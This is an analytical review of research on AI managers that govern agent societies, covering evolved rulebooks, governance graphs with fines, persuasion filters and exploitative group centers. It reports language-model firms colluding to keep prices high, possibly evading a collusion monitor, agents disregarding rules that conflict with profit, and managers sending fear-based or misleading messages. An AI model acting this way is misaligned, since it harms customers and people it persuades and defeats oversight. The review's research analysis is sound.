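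It could not learn this without help. Average cooperation was 5% in eight training runs without example rules to imitate, and 61% with the equal and proportional rules as examples. Training succeeded, in seven of eight runs, only after Oin and colleagues added a rule like the pool-dependent one from the human experiments. Any resemblance between the learned policy and that rule is therefore not independent evidence that the rule is right.

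Oin and colleagues then translated the policy into readable rules, describing each division as a blend of three simple ones: equal shares, proportional shares, and everything to the agent at the center. On networks where all agents have the same number of links, the blend depends on how rich the pool's members are. For the poorest groups, it is about 55% proportional, 40% equal and 4% to the center. For all richer groups, it is at least 86% proportional.

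This is nearly the reverse of the rule for human players, which shares equally only when the pool is almost full. One possible reason is that a simulated agent with too few resources cannot cooperate at all, and a small equal share can let it cooperate again. But the blend fits the learned policy worst for the poorest groups, where its estimate of each agent's share is off by an average of 7 percentage points (an equal share would be 20%).

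A second set of rules also depends on how many links the central agent has. It often leaves more with centers that have few links, uses proportional shares for those in the middle, and divides rich pools around hubs more equally. On newly generated networks, these rules kept cooperation high for 20,000 steps on all four types of network tested. The neural network from which they were derived did well at first, but its performance declined on two of the four. It had been trained on a fixed set of networks in episodes of 200 steps, and averaging its decisions may have removed behavior that worked only under those conditions.

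None of this shows how people would respond, and the people in McKee and colleagues' network experiment did not seem to copy whoever earned more.

### Where imitations can mislead a manager

Human data helped in the voting experiment, since people preferred the manager trained on imitations of human players to the one trained on rational players. The advantage came from groups whose players started with unequal numbers of coins. When all players started with 10 coins, the two managers did about equally well, so a theory of rational behavior may be enough for some problems.

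Imitations learn from people who played under earlier managers, so they may be less reliable when a new manager creates situations those people never faced. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by repeating the whole process. They recorded people playing under a random manager, trained imitations and then a better manager, and recorded new people under that one. They ran this cycle seven times, using the same investment game and about a quarter as much human data as the original experiment.

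As the manager changed, older imitations became less accurate. On data from the fourth round, the normalized prediction error was 23.3% for imitations trained on the first two rounds and 13.8% for those trained on the first three. Part of this gap may come from the extra training data rather than changes in behavior. The final manager won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. Balaguer and colleagues warn that the method is suitable only where it is safe to expose people to unfinished managers.

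The common-pool experiments are more encouraging. The imitations correctly predicted that the simple rule would do about as well as the learned manager, although no one in their training data had played under it. But this was a small game with one decision per round. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that imitations can miss sudden shifts in a whole group's behavior, such as the jump in telephone use once enough people owned telephones. People who know their choices will train a manager may also act differently to influence it, and the imitations would learn that behavior as if it were sincere.

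Using language models instead of trained imitations would avoid the need to record people, but the models can be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds simulated customers wordier, more uniformly polite and less accusatory than real ones. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 15.3% of people's. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. These studies cover conversations rather than economic games, but a manager trained on unusually patient simulated people could learn to treat real people worse than they will tolerate.

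Tests with real people can reveal such mistakes if the analysis includes people who quit. A player dropped out in about 10% of the common-pool games, and Koster and colleagues left these games out of both the results and the training data. Some of those players may have had connection problems, but someone who receives nothing for several rounds also has a reason to leave. The imitations never learned to quit, so the manager could not learn which of its exclusions would drive people away.

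## Written rules for societies of language-model agents

In the common-pool game, a simple sharing rule did about as well as a learned manager and was short enough to explain to the players. When the agents are language models, a manager can write rules that each agent reads in its prompt before deciding what to do. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, searched for good rules automatically. They call a list of rules a constitution and their method Constitutional Evolution.

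### A search over rulebooks

Six agents, all running the open model GPT-OSS-120B, spend 40 turns on a 6-by-6 grid. Three of them need 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. Each agent sees only the squares around it and takes one action per turn. It can move, gather material, deposit it in its team's project, send a message, give material away, steal (which works 40% of the time) or attack (which eliminates the target 25% of the time).

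Every ten turns, an "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited the least. At most two of the six are left at the end, however hard they all work, and an agent can protect itself by sabotaging a rival. The manager's objective, the stability score, is:

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

P is productivity, the average share of the two projects that the teams complete. V is the share of agents that survive, and C is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. With two survivors, S can't exceed 0.5 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.6.

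The search leaves the agents' weights unchanged and starts from a rulebook that tells agents to attack, hoard and look after themselves. A language model receives a rulebook with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and writes an improved version, which the researchers score in two simulated games. Three populations of ten rulebooks develop separately for 30 rounds, except that every five rounds the best fifth of each population spreads to the next. Keeping the populations mostly separate prevents one early idea from taking over all three.

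In the best search, the score rose from 0 to 0.104 in the first round, when the new rules ended the fighting. It reached 0.517 in round 18 and 0.577 in round 23, when a rule called "Deposit First" appeared. The final rulebook has seven rules in order of priority. The first requires an agent carrying anything its team needs to deposit it at once. Later rules require agents to head for whatever their team lacks most, to broadcast only when they find at least two units of a needed resource in one place, and not to attack unless attacked.

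Kumar and colleagues compared this rulebook with three others, using ten games for each:

| Rules | Score | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Turns spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, hoard, protect yourself | 0 | 26% | 0% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 33% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 54.7% |
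| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.9% |

### Where the gain came from

The Overseer determines survival, so survival was the same under the last three rulebooks. The evolved rules' lead over "helpful, harmless and honest" therefore comes entirely from productivity, which rose mainly because agents stopped talking. Kumar and colleagues argue that agents who follow the same precise rules can predict one another and need to communicate less. A simpler explanation is that each message uses up a whole turn. In one of their examples, an agent carrying wood spent its turn announcing that it was going to deposit the wood.

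Two of the ten games used to score the evolved rules came from the search that selected those rules. This overlap matters little, because those two games averaged 0.577 and the other eight must have averaged about 0.551.

The comparison with Claude's rules is less fair than it looks. Kumar and colleagues say Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game without giving the score and states that there is no explicit winner. Claude advised agents to share information through messages, which would make sense if messages had no downside. The model that rewrote rules during the search received the score after every attempt and was also prompted to check whether agents were wasting turns. The result shows the value of feedback more than any limit on what a model can write in one attempt.

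The reported productivity of 91% is impossible under the rules described. Agents gather one unit per turn, so three agents could collect at most 120 of the 150 units of wood (80%) in 40 turns, even if the Overseer removed nobody and the agents never had to walk or deposit. The simulation must therefore have worked differently from its description. The ranking of the rulebooks may still be right, but the percentages are hard to interpret.

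The search can also fail. Three searches with a single population ended at 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, and agents in the last one still spent 65% of their turns on messages and gifts. The two searches with three populations reached 0.577 and 0.530.

### Rules from outside and rules from within

Agents can instead write the rules themselves. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares the two approaches in a public goods game, a trading game and a longer version of the grid world. In the deliberation condition, agents start without rules. Every ten turns, each can propose up to two amendments, and all vote without discussion. In the evolution condition, a rulebook from an earlier search applies unchanged throughout.

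In the public goods game, each of six players receives 10 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back only a quarter of each token. Players can also pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else, and the Overseer regularly removes the poorest. Niranjani and colleagues later lowered the multiplier without changing the evolved rules. The table gives average stability scores over ten games:

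| Game | No rules | Deliberated rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, pool × 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Public goods, pool × 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, pool × 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved rules did best in the grid world and in the original public goods game. In trading, no difference was statistically significant. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that no general rule helps much when the value of a trade depends on what each trader privately wants.

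At a multiplier of 0.75, contributing destroys value, and the evolved rules went from best to worst. Players following them still contributed all 10 tokens and ended each round with 7.5, when keeping everything would have left them with 10. Their income had halved from 15 tokens per round, but the rules' score hardly changed because it measures wealth relative to what full contribution would earn, which had also fallen. The deliberating agents knew the multiplier and did better than agents without rules at every multiplier value.

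Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of evolution's advantage to punishment. The evolved rules require players to spend a token to punish anyone who contributes less than 10. None of the 30 deliberating groups adopted such a rule. Almost all adopted penalties meant to apply automatically, such as a 5% deduction, but the simulation did not carry them out.

The scores suggest instead that the evolved rules worked by getting everyone to contribute, which left nobody to punish. At a multiplier of 1, the group's total income is the same however much anyone contributes, so only punishment can reduce it. Under the evolved rules, the score was almost exactly 0.475 in every game, which is what a group earns if nobody punishes. Groups without rules averaged 0.422, so they must have been punishing one another, even though the paper lists no punishment in any of these games.

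The search also had advantages over the deliberating agents. It was given the scoring formula and could test rules on complete games, while the agents started from scratch in each game and did not see the formula. Niranjani and colleagues also chose each evolved rulebook by its average score on the same ten games whose results they report.

### A fixed rulebook with fines

The rules in both of these studies are only text. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested rules with consequences. Its upper layer is a public "governance graph", a fixed diagram of the legal states a firm can be in and what moves it between them. The graph does not learn, so it is not a manager in the sense used so far, but it is a useful comparison.

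The agents are two firms that sell the same two products in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises:

price = α − (total output) / β

The firms can't communicate, but they can collude by dividing the market. Each specializes in one product, leaves the other to its rival, and charges more than it could under competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rated each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by comparing the firms' specialization and the concentration of each product's market with a competitive equilibrium.

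A program called the Oracle checks for the same patterns during the game, using fixed thresholds. When it finds them, a second program, the Controller, moves the firm one step along the graph, from active to warned, then fined, then suspended. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can't produce for several rounds. Firms can also regain good standing, and each round they read a notice with their status and advice on how to recover.

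If p is the probability that collusion triggers a sanction, S the expected loss from that sanction, and Δπ the extra profit from colluding, the sanctions deter collusion when:

p × S ≥ Δπ

For example, if collusion earns a firm an extra $300 per round and the Oracle detects it half the time, the sanction has to cost at least $600.

The researchers compared the graph with no governance and with a written prohibition of collusion, market division and output restriction. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six possible pairings, with 90 runs for each condition:

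| | No governance | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The graph reduced the average rating in all six pairings. The prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the rating from 3.20 to 2.40 when two copies of Grok-4 Fast competed, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

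These figures probably overstate what the graph achieved for customers. The Oracle penalizes specialization and concentration, and the rating measures the same things, so firms could lower their rating by avoiding the patterns that trigger fines while still keeping prices high. Profits fell by only 16%, and the fines themselves account for some of that drop. The Controller also issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, whereas firms facing a fully effective deterrent would rarely be fined.

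It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the fines. The notices advised firms every round to diversify across products, which is more specific than anything in the prohibition. A test with the same notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

### When a written rule is enough

Written rules greatly changed the agents' behavior in the grid world but barely changed it in the Cournot market. One explanation is that the grid-world agents had little reason to break their rules. An agent that deposits at once helps its team and avoids becoming the lowest contributor, so "Deposit First" is close to survival advice. A firm that obeys the ban on collusion gives up profit, even though the same prompt includes an instruction to maximize long-run profit. The ban itself repeats this instruction, in the form of a directive to choose the quantities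 most profitable for the firm. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) develop this argument in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. They propose designing environments in which compliance is the agents' best response, since agents may treat instructions as optional when these conflict with their goals.

The public goods game shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Players who obeyed the rule "Contribute 10 tokens" lost three quarters of each token they contributed, yet they obeyed it almost perfectly, apparently without anyone being punished. That rule leaves no room for interpretation, whereas a firm can easily interpret its own limits on output as not "artificial". The players' prompt also told them that they needed wealth to survive, but did not order them to maximize it. So a written rule may fail because it is vague, because a stronger instruction competes with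 it, or both. Giving the firms a precise rule, such as producing equal amounts of both products, would help separate these explanations, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested only the general ban.

Experiments in which language models set prices instead of quantities give very mixed results:

- Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning in the prompt reduced prices above the competitive level but did not eliminate them. Subtracting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1.
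- In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), telling a small model with 7 billion parameters to avoid collusion raised its average price from 1.67 to 1.90, close to the monopoly price. Its extra profit nevertheless fell by more than half, so it was simply pricing badly. Fines imposed by a "Warden" agent barely helped, cutting the extra profit from 44% to 39% of a monopoly's.
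- In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents running a model with 32 billion parameters settled on prices 22% above the competitive level when their prompts told them to value future profit almost as much as current profit. When the prompts told both to count only current profit, prices fell to the competitive level. With one agent of each kind, prices were 10% above it.

A warning can therefore do too little or have an unintended effect, and the goal given in the prompt also matters. Fines work only on agents that take them into account. Still, Garra's experiment and the Cournot study suggest that changing the payoffs is safer than relying on a warning when agents are reasonably capable and have a strong profit motive.

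### What learning adds to a rulebook

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found their graph by searching, but they searched by hand over a small number of options. They screened several candidate designs, dropped those that failed to reduce severe collusion, tried the best on a second family of models and varied the main settings one by one. They then locked the design and tested it on new runs, which was a stricter test than the one in Constitutional Evolution. An automated search can try many more rulebooks and may find one that a designer would not have considered.

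Both approaches produce a fixed rulebook. The evolved public goods rules failed at the lower multiplier because the search received no signal that conditions had changed. A manager can detect such a change only if it keeps learning, as the tax-setting language model in the LLM Economist does. *Law in Silico* (2025) describes a simulated society whose language-model legislature regularly reviews the agents' lawsuits and adds, changes or removes laws. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), the agents themselves write laws as computer code and vote on them, and the laws they pass stay in force in later rounds.

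A fixed structure may also stop working when the agents are replaced by a different model. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) based the structure of agent teams on seven historical governments and gave them office tasks such as drafting emails and managing calendars. The agents shared a goal, so the experiment tested coordination rather than control over competing interests.

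Each of three models did best under a different structure. A structure based on Tang dynasty China, in which a reviewer can send plans back for revision, completed 88.2% of the work with MiniMax M2.5, the highest score for that model, but only 27.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lowest for that model. With Kimi K2.5, the reviewer rejected some plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of 23 tasks ran out of steps before the reviewer approved a plan.

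The gap between the best and worst of the seven structures was 45 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model. On a second benchmark with longer tasks, the gaps were at most 12 points, and the Tang structure no longer did best with any model. Fei and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. But the large reversals suggest that a rulebook needs to be retested, and perhaps relearned, whenever the agents' model changes.

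### Rules that people can read

A written rulebook is easier to inspect than a neural policy like the AI Economist's, whose tax rates its creators could not explain intuitively. Anyone who reads the rule "contribute 10 tokens each round" can see that it will do harm if contributions lose value, and can change it before that happens. If a neural manager had learned the same policy, people would have to test it under the new conditions to find the problem.

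But the rules alone don't show how agents behave. The evolved public goods rules included punishment, but the scores suggest that nobody used it. The deliberated rules called for deductions that never happened. The seemingly harmless rule "Be honest" led agents to spend their turns broadcasting. The governance graph is easier to check in this respect, because a program carries out its penalties exactly as written and logs every one.

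A short text also can't account for as many details as a neural network. This may not matter much, since researchers got equally good results when they replaced the earlier managers for taxes and for human networks with fixed rates or a small table of probabilities.

### Rules and goals in the same prompt

The four tests of autonomy give clear results for the governance graph. Firms keep their goal of making a profit, and the rules and penalties they read about are real. They can't opt out, and a suspended firm can only produce nothing. The minimum fine of $200 can turn a small profit into a loss, so sanctions can lower a firm's guaranteed payoff.

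The evolved rules are harder to judge. Agents can still attack, hoard or talk, and nothing penalizes them for ignoring the rulebook, so the rules appear to pass the tests on actions and on the option to decline. But a language-model agent also gets its goals from its prompt, and the follow-up's grid-world prompt includes an instruction to follow the rules when making decisions. An agent that gives away tokens under this instruction may be obeying a rule against its own interest, or it may have adopted the rule as its goal. In the second case, the manager has changed the agent's goal, much as the feudal manager replaced its workers' rewards.

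## Persuasion, and a score for lost autonomy

Besides setting written rules, a manager can try to persuade agents to cooperate, using messages that make cooperation seem right, profitable or urgent. To study the dangers of such persuasion, *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) simulates 80 agents on a network with a few highly connected hubs. Every ten steps, a language model receives the population's average disposition and exposure to earlier messages, then chooses the theme, intensity and type of claim for a new message campaign. The campaign reaches 12% of the agents directly, spreads along their links and gradually fades.

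The researchers expand each proposal into a pool of six, which includes deliberately manipulative alternatives. They compared three ways of choosing from this pool:

- The unrestricted manager picks the campaign with the largest expected effect on cooperation.
- The hard filter rejects fear themes, exaggerated or misleading claims and very high intensity, then picks the most intense campaign left.
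- The full filter, Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance, applies the same bans but also weighs cooperation against the risk of manipulation. It then cuts the dose by 30% and makes exposure fade faster.

An agent cooperates with probability:

1 / (1 + e^−(2.1p + 0.85xs − 0.25))

Here p is the agent's disposition to cooperate, x is its accumulated exposure to messages, and s is its susceptibility to them. An average agent starts with p = 0.42 and s = 0.55, so it cooperates 65% of the time without exposure and 75% of the time with an exposure of 1.

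### The Ethical Cooperation Score

De Curtò and de Zarzà argue that cooperation alone is a poor measure of success, because a manager can get it by frightening or misleading agents. Their Ethical Cooperation Score is therefore a product:

score = cooperation × autonomy × integrity × fairness

autonomy = 1 − 0.18 × (average of xs over all agents)

Integrity concerns the honesty of the messages, and fairness concerns differences between hubs and less connected agents. The paper gives no formula for either. The results are averages over the last 15 of 100 steps:

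| | Unrestricted | Hard filter | Full filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.873 | 0.802 | 0.770 |
| Autonomy | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.985 |
| Integrity | 0.959 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Fairness | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Overall score | 0.645 | 0.733 | 0.741 |
| Average exposure | 1.235 | 0.370 | 0.135 |

The order was the same across five repetitions with different random seeds, although the small gap between the two filters could be due to chance.

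The language model always proposed moral themes and factual claims. The unrestricted manager sent fear-themed messages in all ten rounds because the researchers had put them in the pool. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a rule selects messages only to increase cooperation, and provides little evidence about whether a language model would choose to manipulate.

### How much of the result is built in

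Because the term xs appears in both formulas, any message that makes agents cooperate more through it lowers their autonomy by definition, whether the message is true or false. The full filter also weakens every message it lets through, so it would raise measured autonomy even if it sent the same messages as the unrestricted manager. This weakening seems to matter more than the choice of messages. Campaigns under the full filter were only 11% less intense than under the hard filter, but exposure was almost two thirds lower.

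Without the autonomy factor, the hard filter scores highest at 0.764, followed by the full filter at 0.752 and the unrestricted manager at 0.743. With the factor, the full filter's lead over the unrestricted manager depends on the coefficient of 0.18. Halving the coefficient would cut the lead from 0.096 to 0.053, and doubling it would raise the lead to 0.184.

De Curtò and de Zarzà multiply the four factors because, they say, none can substitute for another. But in a product, a gain in one factor can make up for a loss in another unless a factor falls to zero. Cooperation times autonomy is 0.757 for the unrestricted manager and 0.758 for the full filter, so the extra cooperation almost exactly offset the lost autonomy. The integrity factor also penalizes misleading messages only slightly. De Curtò and de Zarzà describe the fear campaigns as misleading, yet a manager that sent nothing else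 scored 0.959 for integrity.

The paper reports no run without messages. In such a run, agents would have no exposure and therefore an autonomy of 1. If their integrity and fairness were also 1, their score would equal their cooperation rate. Sending no messages would then score higher than the full filter if agents cooperated more than 74.1% of the time.

According to the equation, the full filter's average exposure raises an average agent's initial chance of cooperating only from 65% to 67%. Most of the rise to 77% must therefore come from the agents' dispositions, which also change during a run. The paper doesn't explain how they change, and the autonomy formula leaves them out. If the messages shifted the agents' dispositions, the score omits what may be the messages' most lasting effect.

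### Agents that can take offense

The 80 agents are equations, so they can't recognize a lie or resent being pushed. *LLM-Mediated Demand Response Coordination in Smart Microgrids* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) describes another simulation, in which 30 agents decide whether to reduce their electricity use when demand is high. This study did include runs without messages, in which agents that were pure equations cooperated 72% of the time, compared with 85% when there were messages.

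A second kind of agent was partly driven by a language model. A formula set the agent's basic chance of cooperating, and the model then raised or lowered that chance by up to 30 percentage points based on the message, with smaller changes for resistant agents. These agents cooperated 28% of the time without messages, 33% with structured messages and 27% with free-form ones. The gain from structured messages was 16 decisions out of 300 in a single run.

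A follow-up to the filter experiment, de Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate (2026), in *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, used similar agents and measured autonomy by their reactions:

autonomy = 1 − 0.35 × (persuasion rate) − 0.15 × (backlash rate)

Backlash means that a message made an agent less willing to cooperate. This time, autonomy was higher without the filter (0.856) than with it (0.728). The formula implies that filtered messages persuaded agents about 64% of the time and unrestricted ones about 23%. Unrestricted messages caused more backlash, but backlash lowers the autonomy score less than half as much as persuasion does. The score therefore falls more when an honest message convinces most agents than when most agents reject a lie.

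The study doesn't show whether the new agents or the new formula caused the reversal. It also reports an autonomy score of 0.322 for equation-based agents under unrestricted messages. The new formula can't produce a score below 0.5, so this one must have come from a different formula.

The overall score still favored the filter, by 0.176 to 0, because this version sets integrity to 0 for any misleading claim. Without the integrity factor, the unrestricted manager scored 0.012 higher on average over five runs. De Curtò and colleagues reply that dropping integrity means treating honesty as ethically irrelevant. That is a fair defense of banning false claims, but it doesn't require an autonomy score. The hard filter, which applies the same bans without the extra weighing, did about as well as the full filter on every measure.

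Filtered messages were also labeled as approved by the community, while misleading or fear-themed ones were labeled as urgent warnings. Some of the backlash may have been a reaction to the label.

### Other ways to measure autonomy

Exposure is a reasonable first estimate of a message's influence, but the effect depends on which agent is persuading which. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports that when persuaders competed, direct exposure reliably predicted how agents' stances changed in the next round. In one experiment in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Gemini 3.1 significantly influenced Gemma 4-31B, while Grok 4.20 had no measurable effect on it.

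A more direct approach compares what an agent does with what it would have done otherwise. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measures one agent's influence on another as the distance between two probability distributions:

p(a | m) and p(a) = Σ p(a | m′) p(m′)

The first distribution gives the probability of the second agent's next action a after the first agent's actual move m. The other averages that probability over all the moves m′ the first agent might have made. Suppose a manager sends a message half the time, and an agent cooperates 90% of the time after receiving it and 50% of the time otherwise. The agent cooperates 70% of the time on average, so the message's influence is the distance between 90% and 70%. The paper rewards agents for this influence, but a regulator could limit it instead.

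*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) makes a similar comparison with separate runs. Before a task, some agents have a persuasive conversation, some have a neutral one and some have none. The neutral conversations help separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of having any conversation.

Such comparisons would not distinguish a lie from a useful fact, since both can change behavior equally. They would also miss a change in belief that hasn't yet affected any action. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* found that agents rarely said so when their views shifted, though separate questioning revealed the shifts.

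The comparison also needs a baseline. For recommender systems, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses both a user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed naturally. The first baseline counts ordinary learning as interference, and the second has to be modeled because it cannot be observed. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form their preferences partly through the tools and institutions they use, and that even asking about preferences can shape them. If so, there may be no preferences free of outside influence to use as a baseline.

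Empowerment measures how far an agent's actions still determine what happens. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define it as the information that an agent's next H actions carry about the state that follows them:

E = I(actions; state after H steps)

If an agent chooses equally often between two actions that lead to different outcomes, its empowerment is 1 bit. If a manager makes both actions lead to the same outcome, the agent's empowerment drops to 0, even if that outcome is good. In simulations where an assistant moved boxes to help one user, a bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions.

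This measure works well for blocked paths but is hard to interpret for persuasion. The original definition of empowerment uses the most information an agent's actions could carry about their outcomes. A persuasive message doesn't change that maximum, because both outcomes remain available. Yang and colleagues instead calculate empowerment from the agent's actual choices. If its two actions lead to different outcomes and persuasion raises its chance of cooperating from 65% to 87%, its empowerment falls from about 0.93 bits to 0.56. But it would fall just as much if the agent had reached the same 87% by examining the evidence and making up its own mind.

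None of these numbers shows whether the manager hid what it was doing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats covertness as one of four aspects of manipulation, along with incentives, intent and harm. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), which concerns AI companions for people, recommends reporting several aspects of a user's agency separately. The Ethical Cooperation Score combines four factors, so it alone doesn't show how much autonomy was traded for cooperation, but de Curtò and de Zarzà also report each factor separately.

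### Changing beliefs instead of payoffs

A tax or subsidy changes what an action earns, whereas a message changes only what an agent expects the action to earn or how the agent feels about it. Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), similarly distinguishes coercion, which interferes with a person's options, from manipulation, which "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". According to the entry, philosophers disagree about whether manipulation always undermines autonomy, since someone might manipulate a friend into keeping a resolution that the friend made freely.

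A message doesn't change payoffs, so a self-interested agent can ignore it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a sender must therefore satisfy an "obedience constraint". Under this constraint, a recommended action must be at least as good for the receiver as any alternative, on average over the situations in which the sender recommends it.

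Suppose a manager wants drivers to leave the main road for a shortcut that is clear on a third of days. The shortcut saves a driver 10 minutes if it is clear and adds 10 minutes if it is jammed. Only the manager knows whether it is clear. Without information, a driver stays on the main road. If the manager always reports the truth, the driver takes the shortcut on a third of days and saves 3.3 minutes per day on average.

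The manager can do better for itself by recommending the shortcut on every clear day and on half of the jammed ones. Half of its recommendations are then right, so the driver neither saves nor loses time on average by following them. The driver now takes the shortcut on two thirds of days, twice as often as before, and the manager gets the whole benefit of the information, even if the driver knows exactly how it decides.

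If the driver wrongly believes that every recommendation is reliable, the manager can recommend the shortcut every day, and the driver loses 3.3 minutes each time. The guaranteed payoff doesn't reflect this loss, because the main road is still open. Of the four autonomy tests, only the undistorted-information test detects it.

Experience could teach the driver to stop listening. Lin and colleagues warn that learning agents may do so too soon, because a sender's early messages are nearly random. The 80 agents in the filter experiment can't learn to ignore a message, because exposure automatically raises their cooperation.

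Beliefs can also outlast the message that caused them. *Persuasion Propagation* reports that, in one set of tests with GPT-4.1 nano, the effect of evidence-based persuasion persisted in 71% of cases and faded in 21%. By contrast, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma collapsed once Baumann and colleagues' manager stopped giving rewards.

In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns an agent 1 more whichever move the other agent makes, so no true message about that move can make cooperation the better choice. To get self-interested agents to cooperate, a manager that relies on messages alone has to mislead them about their payoffs or change what they want. True information can help in a repeated game, where agents may cooperate if they expect others to do the same. The equation for the 80 agents contains no payoffs, so it can't show whether cooperating benefited those who did it.

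## Governors that agents can choose and leave

In the persuasion experiments, the researchers decided which messages the manager could send. A manager free to choose would have had no reason to accept their filter, because the filter lowered the cooperation the manager was trying to raise. Managers therefore need outside pressure to hold them to account. Workers in the LLM Economist could vote out their tax planner, and agents could decline a mediator and act for themselves. Agents may also be able to switch managers or become managers themselves.

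Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, study a population in which agents can choose and leave their managers. These managers, called centers, are ordinary members of the population and maximize their own payoff instead of social welfare.

### When the threat to leave works

Suppose that running a group costs κ per round, however many members it has. In a group of m agents, including the center, each pays κ/m. Every member except the center also bears a cost ℓ for giving up control. An agent on its own pays the full κ, so joining makes sense if:

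κ − κ/m ≥ ℓ

With κ = 1 and ℓ = 0.6, the group needs at least three members.

The center can exploit any member, which moves an amount d from that member to the center in every round. Members commit for a term of L rounds and can leave only when it ends. If one leaves, the center's own share of the cost rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), an increase of κ/(m(m − 1)). Let δ be the probability that the game continues after each round, and α the probability that an exploited member notices and leaves. The center does at least as well by treating everyone fairly if:

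α δ^L κ / (m(m − 1)) ≥ d(1 − δ^L)

For d = 0.4, terms of five rounds, a 99% chance of continuing and certain departure, this holds for groups of up to seven. Exploiting one member for a term gains the center about 1.96. That member's departure later loses the center about 2.26 in a group of seven, which makes exploitation unprofitable, but only about 1.70 in a group of eight, which makes it profitable. In larger groups, each member pays less and the center needs any one member less.

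Splitting 30 agents into groups of three to seven requires at least five centers, which gives up some economies of scale. Compared with 30 independent agents, a single group would save 11.6 per round in total, while five groups of six would save 10.

Leaving also punishes the wrong agents. When one of seven members leaves, the fee rises from 0.143 to 0.167 for both the center and the five other members who stayed, so the center bears only a sixth of the extra cost.

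### Thirty agents and their centers

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then simulated 30 agents, all running GPT-6 Luna, for 20 terms of five rounds. After each term, agents could stay, leave, join another center or volunteer to found a new one. In one condition, a randomly chosen agent began as the center of a group that contained everyone. In the other, all agents began independently, one volunteer became a center, and the rest decided whether to join. The researchers ran five matched pairs, in which both runs used the same random draws:

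| | Began with one center | Began without one |
|---|---|---|
| Terms with at least two groups of three to seven | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Agents' time spent in groups of three to seven | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Members' time under exploitation, after the first term | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centers' share of the gains from grouping | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Runs in which members lost overall | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

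Several centers coexisted at some point in each of the ten runs, but no arrangement lasted. Groups grew to as many as 14 agents, the centers exploited their members, the members left, and new groups formed. The first row of the table makes this look more orderly than it was, because a term counts even if it has only two small groups. Agents spent most of their time alone or in groups outside the theory's recommended range.

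A share above 100% means that members as a whole would have been better off alone. The shares are high partly because of exploitation and partly because a center doesn't bear the loss that comes from giving up control. Even a fair center would get 83% of the gains in a group of three, but only 36% in a group of seven.

Starting without a center was associated with less exploitation, but there were only five pairs. Even if all five had differed in the same direction, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.06. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues present the differences as descriptive.

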